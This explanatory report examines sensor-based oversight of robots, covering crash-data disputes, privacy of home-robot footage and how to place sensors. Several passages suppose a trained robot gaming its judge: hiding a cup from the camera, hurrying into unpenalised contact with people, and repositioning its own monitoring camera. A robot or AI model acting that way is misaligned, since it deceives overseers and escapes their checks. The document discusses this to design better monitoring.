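In 2019, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured another person. The driver, George McGee, admitted he had been distracted (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025).

Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas, who examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according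 to a Washington Post investigation quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to the version of the investigation in The Spokesman-Review.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share came to more than $42 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main arguments about the car's design: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system did too little to keep them attentive. Data about the minutes before a crash are directly relevant to both arguments because they can show where Autopilot was active and how the driver and the car responded.

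Marquette Law School also links the punitive damages to suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data. The effect of the recovered data remains uncertain because a verdict doesn't show how much weight jurors gave each piece of evidence. Tesla called the verdict wrong and accused the plaintiffs of inventing a story to blame the car, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*.

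In both cases, the company under investigation controlled the recordings. A robot could make investigators less dependent on the company by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each incident file to an independent party as soon as it saves the file. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The independent party would not receive any images. The manufacturer could still refuse to hand over the file, but it could not plausibly deny that the file had existed, and investigators could check whether the version they received was the original.

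## How does oversight through sensors affect people's privacy?

The sensors used to oversee a robot also record the people around it. The camera that shows a supervisor whether a cup is in the drawer also shows who is in the kitchen and whose letters are on the worktop. Investigating a broken cup the next day requires keeping that footage. Engineers have developed ways to blur, shrink or discard the private parts of the data. They have tested whether robots can still work with what remains, but apparently not whether an overseer can still tell when a robot has failed.

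### Who appears in the recordings

The customer who buys or books a robot has the most control, because they can read the terms, decide where the robot may go and decline the arrangement. Their guests and children may walk into a room where the robot is already filming, without knowing who controls it. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* sets out the principle that people who share a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy, but this is hard to arrange for casual visitors.

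A warehouse worker can object to a robot's cameras, but the employer chose the robot and may not welcome the objection. In its *Stretch Privacy Notice*, which covers a box-moving robot, Boston Dynamics separates performance metrics, such as the number of boxes picked and faults, from service logs, which may include camera images. The company limits access to support staff and certain product staff, and it deletes service logs after six months if it no longer needs them. The metrics can show that the robot faulted, but an investigator would probably need images to find out whether someone was standing too close.

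A remote operator, who controls a robot from somewhere else, is both an overseer and a subject of recording. The operator sees into a home through the robot's cameras, and the system may log every movement the operator makes.

### Cleaning robots in San Francisco

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026 to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes the pilot as open to 1,000 households. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, one trained operator controls each robot and watches its live video for the whole visit. The operators are background-checked employees who work at Tau's premises.

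The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) describes Tau's terms and privacy policy. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists film the entire visit. Tau also stores depth data, the robot's own measurements and the operator's movements, and it uses all of this to train its AI. It doesn't blur faces. The microphones stay off, and the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Customers can put other areas off limits too.

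Tau doesn't offer its cleaning service without filming, which its terms describe as "how the service works". Anyone present can stop a visit, but the customer then loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and it acknowledges that deletion can't undo what a model has already learned. The terms also give Tau a perpetual licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes their account.

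Some of this filming is unavoidable because an operator in another building has to see the room. But the operator needs the video only for a moment to steer the robot, and someone investigating a broken vase might need it for a few weeks. Training future models is Tau's only reason to keep it for years. Tau puts all these uses under one set of terms, so customers can't accept supervision and refuse the rest.

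Leaving the microphones off keeps conversations private, but it also means operators can't hear sounds that could reveal a fault. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises two visits that an MIT Technology Review reporter tried. On the second, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. An operator who could hear the room might have noticed the taps, although the summary doesn't explain why they were missed. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then, so there is little evidence of how often such faults occur.

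Other companies use remote operators less. Gatsby, a rival in San Francisco, charges $150 for a visit without a live operator, PYMNTS reports. Nobody watches remotely during the visit, but the robot may still record. When 1X's home robot Neo needs help with harder chores, an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over its body and cameras, according to Fortune (2025). TechSpot reports that rings on Neo's ears change colour when an operator is in control, and that owners decide when an operator may take over. A guest who knows what the colours mean can tell when someone is watching, but not whether the robot records at other times.

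### The robot vacuum images of 2022

In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took pictures inside people's homes. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, which hired contract workers to label the objects in them, and some of those workers in Venezuela posted pictures in closed social media groups. Eileen Guo reported this in MIT Technology Review in December 2022, after the magazine obtained 15 screenshots, including one of a woman on a toilet.

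iRobot said that the testers had agreed in writing to share data, and that the test robots had hardware and software that its consumer models lacked. The case is therefore not evidence that ordinary Roombas were filming their owners. It does show that footage can escape without anyone breaking into a computer, because the workers had legitimate access to the images.

Tau addresses part of this risk by sending the live feed only to its own premises and letting its labelling contractor view footage but not download it. But someone with view-only access could still photograph the screen, and The Gadgeteer notes that Tau allows remote access to stored video. Courts and police may also want the recordings. A lawyer interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* warned that data people consider private may be sought through a subpoena or search warrant.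 The longer a company keeps footage for possible investigations, the more time there is for any of this to happen.

### What the technical remedies hide

| Remedy | What an overseer may no longer see | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Cracks, labels, a drawer left slightly open | Which resolutions people consider private |
| Blurring | Expressions, and details of any blurred object | How reliably the method conceals things, and whether robots still operate |
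| Depth without colour | Print, colour, a thin film of spilled water | Whether people consider it private |
| Processing on the robot | Anything the robot's software failed to report | No experiment, only recommendations for care homes |
| Exporting only what a task needs | Anything the task didn't require | Success at the task, and what an attacker can infer |

None of the studies used for this table reports how many robot failures an overseer misses once the remedy is in place. The losses in the middle column follow from how each method works, but nobody seems to have measured their size.

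### Low resolution and distance

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, asked people how much detail a robot's camera should capture. In their first online study, 66% of the 62 participants would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with it taking clear images of private information. Participants preferred a camera that captures coarse images to software that degrades sharp ones afterwards. For a face or an identity card, they generally accepted images of 32 × 32 pixels or fewer but tended to prefer 16 × 16 or fewer.

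The second study, with 149 participants, used images from ten journeys by a real robot past a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. Participants saw each scene at four resolutions and three distances, and chose the highest resolution at which the image no longer contained private information. The most common answer was 32 × 32 pixels when the robot was more than 3 metres away and 16 × 16 at about 1 metre. At less than half a metre, most answers were 16 × 16 or 8 × 8. The odds of a stricter choice were 3.6 times as high at 1 metre, and 7.6 times as high at the closest distance, as at the farthest.

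Participants also judged when private information was present but no longer recognisable. These judgements barely changed between the two greater distances, but the odds of a stricter choice were ten times as high close up. Huang and colleagues suggest that robots should lower their cameras' resolution as they approach private things, with settings that the user can adjust.

For an overseer, this rule would take away the benefit of moving closer. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view. At distance D, each pixel in an image n pixels wide covers a strip about

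1.15 × D / n

wide. That is 11 cm at 3 metres with 32 pixels, 7 cm at 1 metre with 16 pixels, and 6 cm at 0.4 metres with 8 pixels. A cup 8 cm across would fill little more than one pixel even with the robot right beside it. The 54 mm opening that counted as success in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues would be smaller than a pixel at all three distances. An image 384 pixels wide, the sharpest in the study, would show details of about 1 mm at the closest distance.

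Huang and colleagues designed their rule for navigation, which needs less detail than checking a cup, and they acknowledge that low resolution can make navigation worse. Their participants were fairly young, averaging about 27 years old in both studies. They looked at pictures instead of living with a robot.

The University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) describes a more drastic design, a camera whose images no person could recognise. The researchers had not yet built a physical version. A human overseer would have to trust software to interpret the images and could not check its interpretation by looking at them.

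### Blurring with a guarantee

Blurring leaves most of the image sharp, but it works only if software finds everything it should hide. According to CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, robot vacuums made by Ecovacs blur any area where they detect a human shape. If the detector misses someone, that person stays visible.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the Roomba picture of a person on a toilet as a reason to want stronger assurance of privacy. In its method, the user writes a rule in formal logic, such as "whenever a person is in view, no face is visible". A model that relates images to text checks each new frame for people and faces. Such models are often overconfident, so the system uses conformal prediction, the procedure behind the alarm threshold in *SAFE*, to convert the model's confidence into a lower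 bound on the probability that the detection is correct. If the probability that the video so far satisfies the rule is too low, the system blurs more and recalculates.

The bounds combine by multiplication. If the earlier frames satisfy the rule with a probability of at least α, and the new frame does so with a probability of at least β, the guarantee for the whole video is

α × β.

The guarantee therefore weakens as recordings get longer. With a bound of 0.999 for each frame and 30 frames a second, the bound for the whole recording would fall to about 0.37 after 33 seconds. This is only a lower limit, so the true probability could be much higher. As with *SAFE*, the guarantee may not hold in places unlike the calibration examples, such as a cluttered bedroom.

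In tests on two large datasets, the edited videos satisfied their privacy rules 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the scenario. Choi and colleagues also ran the method on robots, which continued to operate normally. But a robot's policy can often work without details that a judge needs to evaluate its behavior. Blurring a face may hide that someone flinched as the robot's arm passed, and blurring a letter may hide that the robot filed the wrong one. The method's guarantee covers how much it conceals, but not how much evidence of failure remains.

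### Depth images and processing on the robot

A depth image shows the shape of a room but not its colours, printed text or what is on its screens. In the first study by Huang and colleagues, 77% of participants identified colour images as a threat to privacy, and participants more often saw depth images as protective. An overseer could still use depth to check whether a drawer is closed or a cup has fallen over. In Luo and colleagues' stacking task, however, depth alone could not distinguish the red cube from its near-red decoy, because the two differed only in colour.

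Another way to protect privacy is to interpret images on the robot and send out only the conclusions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend this for older people's homes in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*. They also recommend blurring views when nobody needs the detail, storing summaries instead of raw data, and displaying visible signs of what the sensors are recording. They note that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents may want strict limits on what others record and share.

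If a care robot wrongly reports that a resident didn't fall and then deletes the images, nurses can't check them for the mistake, and the fall is lost as if the camera had never recorded it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose judging such systems by their false alarms per day, their recovery time after faults and the workload they create for staff. Those measures matter in a care home, but they don't include the number of falls the system missed.

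### Exporting only what a task needs

In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) studied robots that keep their detailed view of a home private and share only what another program needs for a particular task. For navigation, this could be a map of the free floor space. To check for collisions, a program needs the shapes of obstacles but not their names.

Xu and Ayday tested such exports in 120 simulated indoor scenes. They trained attack programs to infer private information from the exports, then evaluated the programs on scenes not used in training. One attack had to match a slightly altered copy of an export to the right scene.

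Xu and Ayday compared three navigation exports: an exact map, a map with rescaled coordinates, and a diagram of which areas connect. The robot reached its goal every time with all three, by equally direct routes, but the attack program found the right scene between 53.2% and 97.0% of the time, depending on the export. The exact map was the most revealing. The diagram was more revealing than the rescaled map, although it contained less explicit information about distances. When Xu and Ayday repeated the test with 120 other simulated houses, the rescaled map was more revealing than the diagram. Designers therefore can't assume that a more abstract export is more private.

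Other changes worked better. When the robot had to find an object, it could export the region to search instead of the object's name. This lowered the attacker's Macro-F1 for identifying the object's type from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Making obstacle shapes coarser lowered the attacker's Macro-F1 for identifying the obstacles from 0.704 to 0.556, but it also lowered the F1 score of the collision checks from 1.000 to 0.950.

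Of these studies' findings, the collision result comes closest to measuring the harm to oversight, since a safety monitor might use the same shapes. But it doesn't show whether a monitor could tell that the robot had already knocked something over. The matching attack used altered copies from the same export, so its result doesn't show that someone could recognise a real home from data collected on a later visit.

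A developer could treat oversight as another task with its own data export. For the cup and the drawer, this might contain the drawer's measured position, the force at the wrist and a picture of the inside of the drawer. The export would leave out the family at the table, but it would also leave out the glass that the robot's elbow knocked over, unless someone had anticipated that failure. Researchers could measure such losses by applying each remedy to the labelled videos that Liang and colleagues collected, then checking how many failures people and reward models still find.

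### Watching the person who supervises

Drivers of partly automated cars are overseers too. The car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. This works only if the driver is paying attention, so carmakers check with a sensor that measures the twisting force on the steering wheel, a camera that films the driver's face, or both.

| What the driver is doing | What steering torque suggests | What a cabin camera suggests |
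|---|---|---|
| Holding the wheel and reading a phone | Attentive | Distracted |
| Resting a hand lightly on the wheel and watching the road | Possibly absent | Attentive |
| Sitting in another seat, with a weight on the wheel | Attentive | No driver |
| Watching the road while thinking about something else | Attentive | Probably attentive |

Cameras can also miss things, for instance when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, but they measure something much closer to attention than steering torque does. In its 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In 2021, Consumer Reports got a Tesla to drive around a test track with a weight on the wheel and nobody in the driver's seat.

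Torque sensors also raise false alarms. In a 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. Roughly half of the first warnings came while the drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. The drivers learned to respond quickly with a small movement, which stopped the warning whether or not they were watching the road. A robot's policy can adapt to a weak measurement in a similar way.

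In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation the following April, it said the system for keeping drivers engaged was weak. It had found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand. This is good evidence that drivers were not supervising properly, though it doesn't show how many of the crashes a cabin camera would have prevented.

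A cabin camera films people's faces for as long as they drive, and may film their passengers too. Consumer Reports raised privacy concerns about Tesla's cabin camera in 2021, because the company could receive video from owners who had agreed to share data. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars in internal chats. Those images came from cameras that help the car drive, but cabin video would carry the same risk.

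European law allows cars to monitor drivers but restricts what they record. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. The regulation that requires these systems also forbids them to record continuously or keep more data than they need. Third parties may not access the data, and the system must delete it immediately after processing. The system can therefore use a camera to warn a driver who is looking at a phone without anyone else seeing the picture. The drawback is that crash investigators may have no images of where the driver was looking.

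Companies with remote operators face a similar choice. Tau's log of an operator's movements is like a torque sensor in that it records what the operator's hands did, but not whether the operator was watching when a vase fell. An eye-tracker in the headset could record this, but it would also monitor the employee's gaze throughout a shift.

### Should people be able to refuse?

One argument for fuller recording is that a guest injured by a robot may need the video to prove what happened, and nobody knows in advance which minute will matter. Recordings can also protect a worker or remote operator from blame for something the robot did. If many households refuse recording, the developer's statistics will leave out robot failures in those homes, and the robots may stay less safe in homes like theirs.

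The argument for refusal is that people have good reasons not to want strangers watching them at home, even when those strangers follow the rules. A leak can't be reversed, and a company that collects footage for safety may later use it for other purposes. IAPP warns that people in images can sometimes be identified despite the best anonymisation. Guests have a particularly strong case for refusing, because they never accepted the terms and gain little from the service.

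Separating the uses of the data would settle part of this disagreement. The safety argument supports keeping recordings until people have had time to notice a problem, but it doesn't support a perpetual licence to train on them. A robot could store encrypted video in the home, where only the household could release it after an incident. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* already distinguishes between safety and training recordings. The company links clips of up to 30 seconds from safety events to a rider's account, but says it doesn't do this with recordings for training. Matic's *Privacy Policy* lets owners of its robot vacuums refuse usage logging and clearly states the minor consequence, which is that they have to keep track of the machine's use and order new parts themselves.

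The right to refuse recording should depend on who bears the risk. A driver who looks at a phone endangers other people, so drivers have a weak case for refusing a camera that only issues warnings, but a much stronger one for refusing to let the carmaker keep the video. Someone who lives alone and refuses to be filmed mostly risks their own property, such as a cup. They can reasonably accept weaker evidence, except where the law requires a safety log. A guest has chosen neither the robot nor the recording, and the simplest protection is a robot that stops when the guest objects. Tau's terms let anyone present stop the robot, but a guest may hesitate to do so if the host will lose the fee.

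## How should a limited number of sensors be placed?

A practical way to place a limited number of sensors is to list the failures that matter, weight each by its likelihood and harm, and choose the affordable set of sensors with the highest coverage. Coverage is the share of the total weight that belongs to failures the set would reveal. A developer can solve small cases by hand, and a simple method comes provably close to the best answer in large ones. It is harder to know which failures to list and what each sensor would show.

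### Four failures and four sensors

Suppose a robot arm fetches objects in a kitchen. Its developer is considering a front camera and a side camera in the room, and a camera and a force sensor on the arm's wrist. The figures in this example are invented.

| Failure | Attempts affected | Harm per case | Weight | Sensors that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 6% | 5 | 30 | Front camera, wrist camera |
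| Lost object | 5% | 5 | 25 | Wrist camera, side camera |
| Excessive force | 2.5% | 10 | 25 | Force sensor |
| Contact with a person | 0.2% | 100 | 20 | Front camera, side camera |

Each weight is the percentage of attempts affected multiplied by the harm per case. The weights add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total.

The best single sensor is the wrist camera, which reveals 55. The best pair is the wrist camera and the force sensor, which reveal 80. Any two cameras reveal 75, and so do all three, because no camera shows excessive force. Adding either the front or the side camera to the best pair brings coverage to 100. The front camera is the safer choice if a sensor might break, because coverage stays at 75 or more if any one sensor fails. With the side camera, losing the wrist camera would leave 70.

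If the household refuses room cameras, coverage stays at 80 and contact with a person goes undetected. The wrist force sensor can miss such contact, so the developer would need another way to detect it, such as proximity-sensing skin or joint torque sensors. The household might accept a room camera that blurs its images, but the developer would have to check that the images still showed contact.

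The choice of pair is sensitive to the weights. If the harm of touching a person were 130 instead of 100, that failure would have a weight of 26. The wrist camera and force sensor would still reveal failures with a total weight of 80, but any two cameras would reveal 81. Few developers could justify choosing one of these harm figures over the other. The likelihood is also uncertain, since it takes thousands of attempts to accurately measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in 500.

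### Adding one sensor at a time

Four sensors form only six pairs, but finding the best 20 of 100 possible sites by checking every combination would take on the order of 10²⁰ evaluations, according to *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026). The usual alternative is the greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever sensor increases coverage most. It needs at most 1,810 evaluations here.

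The greedy method works well because coverage has diminishing returns. The front camera reveals 50 on its own, adds 20 to the wrist camera, and adds nothing to the wrist and side cameras together. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If f(A) is the coverage of a set of sensors A, and B contains every sensor in A and perhaps others, then for any further sensor s

f(A with s) − f(A) ≥ f(B with s) − f(B).

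Suppose the best possible set of k sensors has coverage OPT. At any stage, adding all k of those sensors to the ones already chosen would bring coverage to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/k or more of the remaining gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps its coverage is at least

(1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) × OPT.

This is 75% of the best coverage for two sensors and 70% for three. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

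In the kitchen, the greedy method picks the wrist camera and then the force sensor, which is the best pair. But it doesn't always find the best pair. If the force sensor were replaced by fingertip touch pads that reveal lost objects as well as excessive force, the greedy method would still pick the wrist camera first and then add the pads, revealing a total of 80. The front camera and the pads would reveal 100.

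*Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) applied the guarantee to sensor placement, using data that included readings from 54 temperature sensors in a laboratory. It scored a layout by how much its readings reduced uncertainty about the places without sensors. Adding a sensor can lower this score once most sites have one, so the paper's guarantee includes a small correction. In a test with up to five sensors and 16 sites, the greedy layout was always within 5% of the best one.

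They also criticise the common rule of putting each new sensor where its reading would be most uncertain, because it tends to push sensors to the edges of a room, where part of their range is wasted. A developer could make a similar mistake by pointing a camera at the part of a kitchen where the image changes most, if the important failures happen elsewhere.

### Hardware cost against coverage

Sensors rarely cost the same. Suppose each camera in the example costs $150 and the force sensor costs $1,500.

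| Budget | Best affordable set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | Wrist camera | 55 |
| $300 | Any two cameras | 75 |
| $1,650 | Wrist camera and force sensor | 80 |
| $1,800 | Force sensor and any two cameras | 100 |

Raising the budget from $300 to $1,650 adds only 5 points, but another $150 adds 20. A developer who considered only the next affordable improvement might stop at $300 and never detect excessive force.

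Two obvious versions of the greedy method can both do arbitrarily badly when sensor prices differ, as Maio, Alexanderian and colleagues explain in *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026). The first picks the sensor with the largest gain regardless of price, and can use up the budget on one expensive sensor when several cheap ones would reveal far more. The second picks the largest gain per dollar, and can buy a cheap sensor that reveals little, leaving too little money for a much more informative one. Running both versions and keeping the better result guarantees at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best coverage.

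With $1,650, the gain-per-dollar version buys the wrist camera and a room camera, which reveal 75. The remaining $1,350 is too little for the force sensor. The other version buys the wrist camera and the force sensor, which reveal 80. Krause and colleagues describe a slower method that starts from every possible set of up to three sensors and extends each one by gain per dollar, which restores the guarantee of about 63%.

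### Testing positions before installing a camera

A sensor may reveal only the more obvious cases of a failure, although the kitchen table lists each sensor as either revealing a failure or missing it. *Fisher-Information-Based Sensor Placement for Structural Digital Twins* (2026) counts damage as detectable only if it changes a reading by more than the sensor's resolution. One of its rules then picks the position where a sensor can detect damage in the most parts of the structure.

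A developer can also use probabilities. If the front camera shows a wrong object in 80% of cases and the wrist camera in 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so together they cover 94% of the weight of 30, or about 28. These probabilities should describe what the robot's actual judge detects, because a reward model can misread even a clear view.

For cameras, designers can use geometry to fill in much of the table before buying hardware. In *DeltaSeek*, Acharjee and Sakib (2026) simulated a room on a construction site with eight changes for a wheeled robot to find. They compared a camera fixed to the robot's chassis with one on its arm. A change behind a stack of pallets was visible from only 16 of 240 chassis poses (60 positions, each with four directions). Two changes near the ceiling were not visible from any chassis pose, but the arm camera could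 show both.

A moving robot has to reach only one of the 16 useful poses, so the pallets mainly make it drive farther. For the five changes that both cameras found, the robot drove a median of 15.2 metres before the chassis camera first showed the change and 6.0 metres before the arm camera did. A fixed camera can't move to another pose, and one placed at random among the 240 poses would miss the change 93% of the time. Four cameras at random poses would all miss it about 76% of the time, so choosing one camera's position well helps more than adding several cameras at random.

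If no pose works, the developer has to change the camera or its mounting. For a camera at height h, tilted down by an angle p, with a vertical field of view v and a range r, the highest visible point is

h + r × (cos p × tan(v/2) − sin p).

The chassis camera's limit was 2.24 metres, and the changes near the ceiling were only about 12 millimetres above it. By the same formula, levelling the camera would have raised the limit to about 3.1 metres, above the ceiling, at no cost. The simulation assumed perfect recognition and counted a change as visible if at least 5% of its surface was in view. A real judge would probably miss some of the changes counted as visible.

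In *SensorPerch*, Wu, Tong and Bhattacharjee (2026) have the robot itself install the camera. They built a platform that holds a camera and attaches to walls, glass and other flat surfaces by suction. The parts cost about $94 excluding the camera, and $60 of that is for a small computer.

To choose a position, the system scans the room and spends about six minutes building a 3D reconstruction. It generates the view from 100 places where the platform could attach, then tries 50 more near the best ones in each of two further rounds. For monitoring tasks, a model that relates images to text rates how well each view would show the event being monitored. The robot then attaches the platform at the best position.

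The team tested this on five events, including a pot boiling over, a dropped cup and a person falling, with 20 trials of each. Detection rates from the system's positions and from positions chosen by a person were not statistically significantly different, though a test with 20 trials per event could have missed a moderate difference. The system's positions were clearly better than random ones, which succeeded only 20% of the time. They also did significantly better than a fixed camera with a view of the whole scene.

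Wu and colleagues also used the platform to give policies the views they needed. Cutting worked best with a view from above and pouring with one from the side, so no single fixed camera suited both. The system chose these views because they resembled the policy's training images, so they may not show a judge whether the task succeeded.

The method does not yet account for the robot's movements blocking the view, and the battery lasts a little over two hours. If the method were used for oversight, the robot could also remove or reposition the camera used to monitor it. A person or a separate program would need to approve each position and check that the camera stayed there.

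### Can the readings determine the state?

Control engineers often choose sensors by observability instead of coverage. A system is observable if its readings over time, together with the known commands, are enough to work out its state.

Take a drawer whose state consists of its position and speed. A position sensor makes the drawer observable, because software can calculate the speed from changes in position. A speed sensor does not, because the same speeds are possible from any starting position. For a linear system with n state variables, whose state x changes at the rate Ax when there are no commands and whose sensors report Cx, the general test is to stack the matrices

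C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

on top of one another. The system is observable if the rank of the resulting matrix is n, which means that the readings leave no direction of the state undetermined.

This test gives only a yes or a no, so engineers compare layouts using another matrix, the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each part of the state affects the readings. Smocot, Forbes and Sedal (2026), in *Observability-Informed Optimal Sensor Placement for Soft Robots*, used it to place sensors on a 12-centimetre section of a soft, air-powered arm. They estimated the arm's shape from a few sensors and compared this with an estimate from all seven groups of motion-capture markers. The table gives the median errors for one of their scores, which favours layouts that make every part of the state observable.

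| Sensors | Air pressure | Error, chosen layout | Error, evenly spaced layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position sensor | Oscillating | 1.34 mm | 3.01 mm |
| Three position sensors | Oscillating | 0.40 mm | 0.44 mm |
| Three position sensors | Sudden steps | 0.59 mm | 0.53 mm |
| One position and three strain sensors | Oscillating | 5.67 mm | 6.78 mm |

Moving a single sensor from the middle to the tip gave the largest relative improvement. Smocot and colleagues call the tip the intuitive choice, so an engineer would probably have put the sensor there without the calculation. With three position sensors the differences were small, and evenly spaced sensors did better when the pressure changed suddenly. The team also approximated the strain readings from the motion-capture data.

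The choice of score matters too. Another score adds up the observability of all parts of the state, so a layout can score well while leaving one part almost unobserved. Optimizing this score for two position sensors put both near the tip, and the error under oscillating pressure was 0.81 mm, compared with 0.59 mm for even spacing.

Observability works well for a robot's body or a drawer, because engineers can write equations of motion for them. It is less useful for the whole kitchen, because it covers only the state in the model and does not account for harm. A sensor layout could determine the arm's shape to within a millimetre and still give no evidence about whether the arm had touched someone.

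### Can someone identify the fault in time?

Evidence of a failure may appear too late or look the same as evidence of another failure. Engineers call a system diagnosable if its sensor readings are enough to identify each type of failure within a bounded time after it happens.

*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a pump with a pressure sensor and a valve with a flow sensor. The controller opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve, then repeats the cycle. If the valve sticks closed, the sensors show pressure without flow once the pump starts. If the valve sticks open, the readings stay normal forever, because the controller closes the valve only after stopping the pump, when nothing would flow through it anyway.

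Either a sensor for the valve's position or a different order of commands would solve this. If the controller closed the valve while the pump was running, continued flow would reveal the fault. Similarly, a robot could reopen a drawer in front of a camera at the end of a task, which would show the cup without a camera inside the drawer. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) warns that designing the controller and the diagnostic system separately can affect which faults are diagnosable.

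In *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis (2010) define the time limit exactly. A set of sensors can identify a fault within k steps if no run in which the fault happened at least k steps ago gives the same readings as a fault-free run. Software can check this efficiently for a model with a finite number of states. A rolling buffer must be at least as long as the longest time limit among the listed failures.

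Their method can also switch sensors on only when needed. In one example, a fault has occurred if event a is followed by event b. The system uses the sensor for a until a occurs, then switches to the sensor for b, which halves the energy used. A camera inside a drawer could likewise switch on only when the drawer starts to close, so it would also record less of what the household does.

Few developers have such a model of a home. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (2026) uses a simpler check for faults in buildings, comparing the available types of data with a list of possible causes. A similar check can be applied to the kitchen table, assuming each sensor only raises an alarm. With only the wrist camera and the force sensor, a wrong object and a lost object would both trigger just the wrist camera's alarm, so an overseer could not tell them apart without looking at the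 images. Adding the front camera would distinguish them, because only the wrong object triggers its alarm.

### Where these methods fail

Coverage of 100 means only that the sensors reveal every failure on the list. A camera's ability to show unlisted failures does not count toward coverage. Reviewing randomly chosen recordings can reveal failures to add to the list, and a developer can reserve one sensor for a wide view that may capture others.

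Maximising the area in view is a poor substitute for listing what the sensors need to observe. Lee, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Informative Sensing for Monitoring Dynamic Indoor Environments via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that covering more space is only weakly related to monitoring people accurately. In their simulations, robots that learned to improve their estimates of people's locations outperformed robots that followed standard coverage methods.

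The greedy guarantee breaks down when evidence needs two views together. Suppose a front camera and a side camera can jointly show whether one cube rests on another or stands behind it, a failure with weight 40, but neither can show it alone. Two other sensors each reveal a separate failure with weight 10. The greedy method picks those two, for a total of 20, because either camera adds nothing by itself. *Sensor placement minimizing the state estimation mean square error* (2020) uses a more general guarantee for problems in which diminishing returns hold only partly:

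(1 − e^(−αγ)) / α.

Here γ measures how close the problem comes to having diminishing returns, and α measures how much a sensor's contribution can shrink as others are added. When both equal 1, the guarantee is the usual 63%. In the cube example γ is zero, so there is no guarantee. Checking every pair and triple first would find the two cameras, but with 100 possible sites that would mean checking 161,700 triples alone.

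Policies that adapt to the layout cause a deeper problem, because the weights come from how often the robot fails before training. Suppose the developer installs the wrist camera and the force sensor, and training then halves the three failures they reveal. Contact with people, which nobody penalises, triples because the robot has learned to hurry. The revealed weight falls from 80 to 40 and the hidden weight rises from 20 to 60, so coverage drops from 80% to 40% even though the sensors haven't changed.

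*Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how to choose sensors when the policy will adapt to them. The designer picks sensors within a budget, and an agent then follows the best policy available with their readings. The agent and the designer have the same goal in that problem, but in oversight, training maximises the judge's score while the designer cares about the true value J. If π_S is the policy that results from judging with sensor set S, the designer wants the affordable S with the highest J(π_S). Finding it exactly could mean retraining the robot for every candidate set.

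This value may not have diminishing returns either. In the earlier cup-and-drawer calculation, hiding the cup stopped being worthwhile once the judge had a clear view in more than one episode in six. If two cameras each gave a clear view in a different 10% of episodes, they would together remove the incentive to hide the cup, though neither would do so alone.

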